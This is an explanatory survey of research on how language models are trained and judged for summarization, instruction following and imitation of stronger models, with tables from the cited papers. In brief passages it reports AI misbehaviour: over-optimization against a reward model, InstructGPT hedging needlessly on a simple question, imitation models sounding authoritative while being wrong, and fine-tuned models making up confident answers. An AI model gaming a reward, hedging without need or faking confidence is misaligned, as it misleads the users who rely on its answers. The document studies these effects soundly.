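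The 2024 paper studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods also over-optimized, and the same curve fitted the win rates that GPT-4 gave their outputs. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### GPT-3 against models trained on the references

By 2022, users could get a summary from a general-purpose model without training it on reference summaries for the task. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared one such model with two that had been trained on references, BRIO and T0. The general-purpose model was a version of GPT-3 from the same series as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. BRIO was the leading specialized model, with one version for CNN/DailyMail and another for XSum, a set of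 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization on both datasets.

The researchers collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring and early summer of 2022, too recent to be in the standard CNN and BBC test sets. Three people read each article's summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers did not define quality, but asked readers to choose based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The table shows how often the majority picked each model, along with ROUGE-L scores on 500 older articles from each test set.

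| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: best / worst | 36% / 24% | 8% / 67% | 58% / 9% |
| CNN: ROUGE-L | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| BBC: best / worst | 20% / 56% | 30% / 29% | 57% / 15% |
| BBC: ROUGE-L | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |

People chose GPT-3's summaries most often, but its ROUGE-L scores were the lowest by a wide margin. Researchers had generally trusted ROUGE when scores differed by five points or more, and here BRIO scored about 7 and 20 points higher than GPT-3. GPT-3's summaries were nine words longer on average, but the difference in length correlated only weakly with the votes (0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC).

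The BBC result also shows how poor references can harm a model. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as its summary and trains models to write that sentence from the rest of the article. The first sentence often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates it well has to add details that its input doesn't support. People who voted BRIO the worst often mentioned misleading or incorrect information. About 30 percent of BRIO's first attempts at BBC articles were so bad that the researchers replaced them, so the comparison was generous to BRIO.

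Metrics that work without a reference did no better at matching the human ranking across both sets. Several gave GPT-3 low scores for factual accuracy on the CNN articles, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found an error when they read its summaries. Developers had trained some of these metrics using reference summaries as examples of correct ones. They had tested the others only on older models trained to imitate references, so those metrics' settings suited the errors that the older models made.

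The votes were less decisive on individual articles. GPT-3 got all three people's votes on fewer than 30 percent of them, and BRIO got at least one vote on more than 60 percent of the CNN articles. Goyal and colleagues conclude that no single definition of a good summary exists, and they attribute the failure to the available datasets. They write that if a developer collected a large set of excellent summaries, a model trained to imitate them might well beat GPT-3.

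Language models soon proved useful as judges of summaries too. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) prompted a later version of GPT-3 with four human-rated summaries and had it rate a new one. On CNN articles, it ranked GPT-3 first, BRIO second and T0 third, as human raters did, while ROUGE-L again put GPT-3 last. However, the judge was closely related to the GPT-3 model it ranked first, and it scored that model less than 0.01 above BRIO on a scale from 0 to 1.

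### How researchers evaluate summaries in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually ask people or model judges to rate several qualities separately and to check factual claims one by one. SummEval is still a common test for model judges. It contains human ratings of the coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance of 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) had 17 openly available models rate the same summaries and compared them with eight human raters. The summaries came from 16 older systems, so a judge that does well on SummEval has shown that it can rate the output of much weaker models than the ones it will usually grade.

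Model judges can also rate the same material differently from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times. Llama 3.1 averaged 59.1 percent against human labels in a single run and 61.4 percent with a majority vote of the three runs, where chance is 50 percent. How well a judge could replace a person varied greatly across datasets, though newer and larger models generally did better.

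Another concern is that model judges may favor text written by models. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine small models pairs of summaries, one human and one machine-written, and counted a choice only if the judge made it in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and nearly all of them preferred the machine's most strongly when it shared few words with the human one. When the two were similar, judges tended to choose by position, favoring either the first or the second summary. Fang and colleagues treat the preference for machine summaries as a bias. But they collected no human judgements, and about half their articles came from CNN/DailyMail, where labelers had also rated the human references below some alternatives, so some of the judges' choices may have been right.

 

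*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The material included Chinese fiction, European Union law, science papers, news and recorded talks. Annotators saw the human reference and the five model summaries unlabeled and in random order. They rated each summary on four qualities, then ranked all six. The human summary beat each model in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons. It scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence.

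The models might have seen the published references in training, so the researchers also paid people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools. With the new summaries, the human lead on informativeness grew on all five datasets. The lead had ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and it now ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. On the science papers, it was three times larger for the longest third of documents than for the shortest third.

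Liu and colleagues suggest that annotators in earlier studies preferred the models' summaries because a single overall vote can reward fluent style over content, a problem that also affects public votes on chatbots. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own annotators also preferred the human summaries when judging them overall. The references were probably better than news highlights, and many of the documents were longer and harder. The annotators also differed, since Goyal and colleagues had asked people to follow their own taste, whereas Liu and colleagues accepted only the 167 of 787 applicants whose ratings were close enough to those of experts.

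The five models also served as judges, and the researchers left out each model's ratings of its own summaries. Like the annotators, the judges favored the human summaries, and they matched the annotators' preference on 72 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being rated. Including the self-ratings changed some results. For example, GPT-5.4's summaries went from 0.02 points behind the human ones on coherence to 0.13 points ahead.

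To check facts, Liu and colleagues used four programs that split a summary into single claims and look for evidence, mostly on the web. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries. The choice of evidence affects these scores because human writers often add background that the source leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had marked down news highlights for such additions, which looked invented to anyone who had only the article. On the science papers, human summaries scored below the models' average when the programs checked claims against the paper alone, but their scores recovered when the programs could also consult outside sources.

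## Instruction following: public datasets compared with what users ask

A summarization dataset covers one task, but people ask a general-purpose model to do many, so its developers have to decide which ones to train it on. In 2021 two research groups rewrote dozens of existing academic datasets, each with its own reference answers, as instructions. The next year OpenAI compared models trained on these collections with InstructGPT, which had learned largely from requests by OpenAI's own customers. Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT.

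### How FLAN and T0 turned datasets into instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, describe FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have cost too much, so they collected 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each, with gaps that a program fills from the dataset's examples. One of the datasets, PiQA, lists practical goals, each with a good and a bad way to reach it. In FLAN's version of one example, the model is given the goal of removing the smell from a garbage disposal and has to choose between grinding up ice cubes made of soda and ice cubes made of vinegar. The reference answer is the vinegar option, copied word for word, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce it.

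In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) did much the same with T0, the smaller model whose news summaries readers later ranked well below GPT-3's. The researchers encouraged the 36 contributors who wrote the templates to vary their style. In one template, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posted questions are the same and can be merged. The researchers left out datasets that were not in English, contained code or needed specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine.

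Both groups tested their models on kinds of task they had kept out of training. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and T0 matched or beat it on 9 of 11. FLAN had learned something from the instructions themselves, since a version that Wei and colleagues trained on inputs and outputs without instructions averaged 37.3 on four kinds of unfamiliar task, compared with 55.2 for FLAN.

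These tests required little writing. T0's 11 datasets all offered a fixed set of options, and the researchers counted the option to which T0 gave the highest probability as its answer. FLAN did have to translate sentences and describe data in words, and Wei and colleagues scored those outputs with BLEU and ROUGE.

### What OpenAI's customers asked for

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort customers' requests into ten categories. Generation is writing something new, such as an advertisement, an email or a story. Open question answering covers questions like "Who built the statue of liberty?" In closed question answering, the customer supplies a text or a list of options to answer from.

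The right-hand column of the table shows which of FLAN's datasets come closest to each category, though the matching is approximate. The number of datasets is still a fair guide to what FLAN was trained on, because training gave the same weight to every dataset with more than 3,000 examples.

| Request | Share of requests | Closest FLAN datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 4 that turn data or keywords into sentences |
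| Open question answering | 12.4% | 3 of general-knowledge questions |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | None |
| Chat | 8.4% | 2 of conversational questions about a passage |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 8 for translation |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 11 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 14 on sentiment, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another |
| Other | 3.5% | |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 12 on reading comprehension and common sense |
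| Extraction | 1.9% | None |

Generation and brainstorming made up 57 percent of the requests but correspond to only four FLAN datasets, while classification and closed question answering made up 6 percent and correspond to 26. FLAN's training did include some freer writing, because up to three of the templates for each dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging one. The reference was then just one of the many reviews a person might have written.

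OpenAI's figures do not represent all use of its models either. The requests came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and not from the products that customers had built on them. Ouyang and colleagues removed requests that shared a long opening and kept at most 200 from each customer, which reduces the weight of heavy and repetitive use. For most of the project, customers also came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

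### The comparison on customers' requests

To compare the training data fairly, Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on T0's, with about a million examples each. They did not use the original FLAN and T0 models because those differed in size and design. From each training run they kept the version that their reward model scored highest on customers' requests, which if anything favored these two models. The FLAN model's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

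InstructGPT started from the same GPT-3. It first learned to imitate answers written by contractors, then went through the kind of preference training that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries.

Contractors compared the models' outputs on requests from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time, give or take 4 points. The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a good introductory prompt. Two of the researchers had found that prompt in a contest, after experimenting for an hour each.

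Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that public datasets concentrate on tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. The other is that public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those real users write. The FLAN experiments give the second explanation some support. Using up to four datasets for each kind of task instead of one raised scores on unfamiliar tasks by almost 10 percent on average. Rewording the same dataset in more ways made little difference to FLAN but helped T0.

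### Task mix or training method?

The FLAN and T0 models learned only by imitation, while InstructGPT also had preference training. So we can't conclude from the 78 and 79 percent alone that the academic tasks were at fault. An imitation-only baseline, GPT-3 fine-tuned on contractors' answers to 12,725 prompts, makes the comparison more informative because it had no preference training either.

Raters preferred the FLAN model to this baseline only 29.8 percent of the time, and the T0 model 26.8 percent. These are wide margins, although Ouyang and colleagues describe the two models as "slightly worse" than the baseline. All three models started from the same GPT-3 and learned by imitation, so preference training can't explain the gap. The amount of data can't explain it either, because the baseline saw fewer than a quarter as many examples as the FLAN model, even counting its 16 passes over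 the prompts.

But the baseline's data differed in more than the choice of tasks. Contractors wrote its reference answers with guidance from OpenAI, and contractors from the same team judged the outputs. Many of FLAN's references are a single word or a copied option. The baseline may have won partly because its references taught it the style the judges expected. One could test this by having the contractors write full answers to the academic tasks and training a fourth model on them.

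Contractors invented 89 percent of the baseline's prompts, basing some of them on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. This suggests that a developer can get a good part of the benefit without real requests, by using plausible ones with carefully written answers.

InstructGPT beat the baseline 73.4 percent of the time. Preference training probably accounts for much of that, but this stage also added 31,144 prompts, all from customers, so the gain is not due to the method alone. The two win rates also don't combine as chess ratings do. If they did, InstructGPT would have beaten the FLAN model about 87 percent of the time. Better data and preference training both seem to have helped, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

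### Whose requests and whose preferences

The test requests came from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT, who phrased them for that model and probably returned with the kinds of task it already did well. Because this could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, Ouyang and colleagues also compared the two models on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. The results hardly changed, but for the FLAN and T0 models they report results only on requests written for InstructGPT.

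About 40 contractors supplied the training answers and preferences and did the main evaluations. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so InstructGPT had not simply learned the first group's preferences. But both groups came from the same two agencies, and neither had written the requests. The customer's intention was unclear in 7.9 percent of the test requests.

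Training on preferences may also have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the ball's weight and the pumpkin's material, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward outputs that admit uncertainty. A rater who follows such an instruction closely can end up preferring a less useful answer.

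### Losses on academic tests

Preference training also lowered scores on several academic tests. SQuAD contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require counting or comparing numbers in a passage, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a paragraph. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt contains no worked examples.

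| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | Preference training alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word overlap) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (word overlap) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last two columns differ because, while training InstructGPT to give answers the reward model scored highly, the researchers also kept training it to predict ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 first learned from. This recovered much of the loss on SQuAD and translation and hardly changed raters' preferences. In tests on a smaller model, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not recover the loss, even at 100 times its usual strength.

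Preference training did not cause all of the losses, since most of the fall on DROP had already appeared in the baseline trained only by imitation.

Part of the loss may also come from the scoring. SQuAD and DROP use F1, which combines the share of output words found in the reference with the share of reference words found in the output. In one DROP example, the question is which age group had the second most people, and the reference is "25 to 44". The answer "People aged 25 to 44 came second" contains all three reference words, but its other four words are not in the reference, so it gets a simple F1 score of 0.6. A model that has learned to answer in sentences will lose points this way even when it is right.

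Worked examples in the prompt show a model the expected format, and scores with them fit this explanation. On DROP, InstructGPT's score rose from 15.2 to 33.3 with examples, close to GPT-3's 35.3, and on SQuAD the two models were level at about 70. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 by 3 BLEU points on translation. The examples may also have helped in other ways. Format can't account for everything, since the model with preference training alone remained 18 points behind GPT-3 on SQuAD even with examples.

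When customers asked for a summary of a text or answers drawn from it, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. SQuAD and DROP test the same kind of skill, but judged by those datasets alone, InstructGPT would have seemed worse than GPT-3 at working from a text.

### The reply from the Flan Collection

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) defend training on public datasets. They accept that human feedback produces strong results on open-ended tasks, but say it worsens performance on many traditional ones. They also point out that companies rarely publish their feedback data, so other researchers can't study or improve it. Citing Chung and colleagues (2022), they argue that instruction training alone can improve how people rate a model's open-ended answers. They consider it an open question how far a developer can get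 without paying people for answers or ratings.

To test what a better public collection can do, the researchers assembled 1,836 tasks, including those from FLAN and T0, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on them. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, it scored 50.3 without worked examples, compared with 41.4 for the same model trained on the original FLAN data. Scores on unfamiliar tasks kept rising as the researchers added more tasks, except in the smallest model. When they left out the reversed versions of tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7.

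Some of the lead that OpenAI's imitation-only baseline had over the FLAN and T0 models may come from the format of its training prompts rather than from a closer match to the tasks people want. Like InstructGPT, the baseline was trained on a mixture of prompts, some with worked examples and others with only an instruction. Longpre and colleagues call this mixing an underappreciated design decision. They found that including worked examples in as little as 5 percent of the training templates could greatly improve a model's performance on instructions given without examples.

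These results strengthen the case that variety matters. They are less informative about whether public datasets can replace requests like those from customers, because MMLU and the other main tests in these experiments have fixed answers. A model could improve on all of them and still write a poor advertisement. The two sides agree more about what developers should do. Ouyang and colleagues write that the most broadly capable model would learn from both kinds of data, and Longpre and colleagues expect human feedback to add to the benefits of instruction training.

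### What people ask for in 2026

OpenAI's customers in 2022 were a small group, and ChatGPT's users in 2026 ask for a different mix of tasks. Practical guidance made up over a quarter of ChatGPT messages in September 2026, whereas only 3.9 percent of InstructGPT's test requests asked for advice. Practical guidance is the broader category, but the gap is so large that the two groups probably did want different things. Writing made up about a fifth of the ChatGPT messages, less than half the share that generation alone had in 2022. A test that kept the 2022 proportions would be far more realistic than FLAN's datasets, but it would still give too much weight to writing and too little to advice.

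Common benchmarks are further from this mix. Most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed rely at least partly on exact matching, which rarely suits requests for advice or help with a letter. Mathematics, where answer keys work well, accounts for only a small share of ChatGPT messages. WildBench, a later benchmark, takes its tasks from real conversations with chatbots.

The most common requests are also not necessarily the most important. A wrong answer about a medicine can do more harm than many dull birthday messages, but a developer who weights a test purely by how often people ask for something will treat the two mistakes as equal.

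## Copying a stronger model: gains in style and in ability

OpenAI had customers to supply requests and contractors to write answers, but most other developers had neither. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many of them began using its outputs as a cheaper source of reference answers. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a smaller, openly available model to reproduce these outputs. Researchers call the smaller model the student and the model it copies the teacher. Vicuna's developers claimed that their student model had reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

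Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the imitations close to ChatGPT, but tests with answer keys showed almost no gain in knowledge or skill.

### How the researchers built the copies

Most of the training data came from conversations people had already posted online. The researchers took about 90,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, a website where users share their ChatGPT conversations, and kept about 50,000 after removing duplicates and non-English dialogues. They added 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. The requests were varied, with an average BLEU similarity of only 8 percent between each request and the one most like it, compared with 61 percent in a large academic collection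 of instructions.

They also built a small dataset for copying ChatGPT on a single task, Natural Questions, which asks for facts such as who sang a song or when a team last won a title. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five question-and-answer pairs drawn from a pool of ten and asked it to write similar ones. This produced 6,000 examples with answers of a few words each.

The student models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The researchers varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

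### High ratings and flat test scores

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, though they favored ChatGPT slightly more. Larger copies got higher ratings, but extra training data soon stopped helping.

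The researchers then tested the students on MMLU, on Natural Questions and on HumanEval, which runs short programs against tests. The broad ChatGPT data did not improve the students' scores on any of the three, even when the researchers added more of it. The table gives the LLaMA models' scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
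|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

Some of these differences probably come from format. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a student that has learned to chat can lose points for correct answers, as InstructGPT probably did on DROP. The narrow dataset may have helped partly because it taught the students to answer in a few words. But the copies also gained nothing on MMLU, where format is a weaker explanation because the questions are multiple choice.

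Gudibande and colleagues attribute the crowd workers' failure to notice this to style. They compared their copies' answers with ChatGPT's, and compared two sets of ChatGPT answers with each other to get a rough upper limit on similarity.

| | LLaMA before copying | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
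| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a user asks how one machine learning method improves on an older one. ChatGPT and the copy both answer with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the copy's is completely wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the subject would have trouble telling them apart. The ratings also couldn't show weak programming, because the researchers had left out coding requests that crowd workers could not judge. Testing against answer keys has its own faults, but here it revealed a problem that people's preferences did not.

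The copies did improve in some ways that matter to users. They stayed on task, unlike the original LLaMA models, and produced less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation is a good way to teach behavior to a model that already has the necessary ability. They did not try preference training or more selective data collection, either of which might have worked better.

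### Can new facts teach a model to guess?

Gudibande and colleagues also suggest that copying a better-informed model can teach a student model to make up answers, an idea they credit to John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others. Suppose the teacher correctly names the founder of an obscure record label, but nothing in the student's earlier training points to that name. Training on this answer can make the student memorize the name, but may also teach it to respond to questions about other obscure labels with a confident, made-up name. "I don't know" would have been a better reference answer for this student, even though the teacher's answer was true.

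Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested part of this idea with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first had to find out which facts the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers to each. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. For example, when they asked where a place called Benedict is, the model gave answers including Louisiana and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County.

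They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to rely on what it knew before fine-tuning. A lower score therefore means the model gets more of its old knowledge wrong.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did clear harm. A simple formula fitted the results well, explaining 86 percent of the variation in test accuracy:

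accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The effect also appeared, more weakly, on kinds of question that were not in the training data. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model had known best fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

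This supports the idea that unfamiliar references can damage a model's use of what it knows, but it doesn't explain the 2023 results. Gudibande and colleagues trained their copies for a single pass, while most of the harm to PaLM 2-S came after many passes. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, on short answers. They measured errors rather than confidence, and counted forgetting a fact the same as inventing an answer.

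*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) is closer to the proposed mechanism. It describes a 2024 finding that models answer unfamiliar questions the way their training examples answered such questions. If those examples are confident, the model's guesses will probably be confident too.

One remedy is to change the reference answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, whereas the model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0 percent right. The change reduced the share of all questions answered wrongly from 57 to about 22 percent. It also reduced the share answered correctly from 43 to about 36 percent,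 so a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" would rank the more cautious model lower.

### Copying worked reasoning

Copying has been much more successful when the references contain long worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a large model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The main reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key or the program passed its tests, and the model could solve the problems in any way. It learned to write long solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

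The company then used about 800,000 examples to train smaller Qwen and Llama models by imitation alone. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They also removed solutions that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages.

The table compares some of the students with two leading commercial models of 2024. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

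| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, copying R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, copying R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, copying R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

These gains can't be a matter of style, because a confident tone doesn't improve the score on a competition problem with a numerical answer. Copying also beat more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. But the teacher had gained much of its ability through reinforcement learning, and none of the students in the table matched it. Guo and colleagues write that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

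The gains were also uneven. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on GPQA, which depends more on knowing science. This fits the idea that copying transfers methods of working more easily than facts.

### Why copying worked in 2025 and not in 2023

The two studies differ in several ways, so no single cause can explain the contrast. The most plausible one is what the references contained. Unlike a fact about a record label, each step of a worked solution follows from earlier steps. A student may already be able to do most of these steps but may lack the habit of checking a result and going back after a mistake. Guo and colleagues note that answers written by people often leave out this checking and correction.

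Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) give this explanation some support in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They found that what a student learned depended heavily on the structure of the reasoning and little on the content of individual steps. Training on solutions with wrong answers did hardly any harm, which suggests that keeping only correct solutions was not the main reason for DeepSeek's success. In a sense these students were also copying a style, but a style of working through a problem, which affects whether the answer is right.

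The match between training and testing matters too. About 75 percent of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and programming, and most of the tests were in those subjects. Gudibande and colleagues had also succeeded when they trained on questions like those in the test. DeepSeek's dataset was far larger, at about 4.3 billion tokens compared with at most 150 million in the 2023 study. Its students also started from newer models, which fits the 2023 study's conclusion that a better starting model helps more than extra imitation data.

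### Correcting a student's own attempts

As in summarization, a student that imitates finished solutions gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own solution, without a reference answer, while the teacher scores every token.

*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a common version of the quantity that training tries to make small. For a problem x, it is:

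D = E [log (π_S(y|x) / π_T(y|x))]

Here π_S and π_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a solution y, and E is the average over solutions the student generates. This is the same KL divergence that limited drift in the summarization experiments, with the teacher in place of the imitation model. It penalizes the student heavily for generating solutions to which the teacher gives low probability, but hardly at all for missing good solutions.

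Suppose the problem is 3 + 4 × 3, and the student writes "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21". Reinforcement learning would only mark 21 as wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that such feedback doesn't show where the mistake happened, which makes learning slow. A teacher's probabilities can show where it happened. If the student gives the token where it goes wrong a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.02, that token adds log(0.5/0.02), or about 3.2, to the total.

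McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a student trained this way solved 70 percent of AIME 2024 problems, and that the method matched reinforcement learning using about a tenth of the computing. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have reported moving toward this kind of training.

The teacher's corrections have a limit. In the same sum, once the student has written "7 × 3 =", the teacher also predicts "21", so the wrong answer itself adds almost nothing to the total. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that when an attempt already contains an error, training on what follows brings the student closer to the teacher without making it more accurate. The method's published successes come mostly from cases where the student's attempts were already largely correct.

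*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a teacher and its student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must be able to do something the student has not already seen in training, not just score higher. But the work on unknown facts suggests that a teacher can be too far ahead of its student to be useful.

### Giving the references to a judge

Unlike mathematics problems, most requests for advice or writing have no answer key. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to copy reference answers to such requests and also showed those answers to a model judge that compared other outputs.

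The first test was whether references made judges more accurate. Eleven open models judged pairs of outputs that people had already compared, with an answer from GPT-4o as the reference. The judges agreed with people 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 73.7 percent for a similar prompt without a reference. Agreement was only 74 to 75 percent with earlier prompts that included a reference but gave less guidance on using it. It was 77.7 percent with a prompt that asked which output was more similar to the reference, so judges did better when they used the reference as an aid than when they measured closeness to it.

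The researchers paid about $40 to have DeepSeek-V3 answer 60,000 training requests, then fine-tuned two small models on these reference answers. Each model then wrote five new answers to every request and judged them by comparing all ten possible pairs, with the reference answer in view. In a second stage of training, the researchers used the best and worst answers for direct preference optimization (DPO).

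DPO has the same loss as the reward model for summaries, but it calculates the score r from the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before this stage, and β controls how strongly training keeps p close to p₀. The loss falls when the probability of the better answer rises relative to that of the worse one.

The table shows how the trained models did on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an OpenAI model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The models in the last four rows were all trained starting from the model fine-tuned on the references.

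| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, choosing by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, own judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, own judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
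| Then DPO, separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Training with a judge that saw reference answers beat direct training on the same references by 16.5 to 21.2 points. Most of that gain came from the second stage of training itself. A judge without references gave a gain of 11.6 to 16.3 points, and the references added another 2.3 to 5.6. The smallest addition, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. Still, the small models matched a separately trained reward model without any new human preferences.

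Direct copying also did well. Fine-tuning Llama on the references alone beat DPO with the reward model from the same starting point, by 53.9 to 49.2 on AlpacaEval and 42.2 to 40.4 on Arena-Hard. Unlike the 2023 copies, these models were not separately tested on facts. Both benchmarks rely on model judges, and in 2023 GPT-4 rated the copies of ChatGPT much as the crowd workers did. AlpacaEval's scores adjust for length, but some of the gains could still come from sounding more like DeepSeek-V3.

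Shi and colleagues also repeated the Llama training with references from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. Showing the judge these references added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard, which has more programming and mathematics. With the original references, both Llama and Qwen also gained substantially on programming and mathematics requests, where a judge can often use the reference to check whether an answer is right. On creative requests, the original references helped Llama considerably but Qwen much less.

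## Question answering: answer keys, exact matching and the reward for guessing

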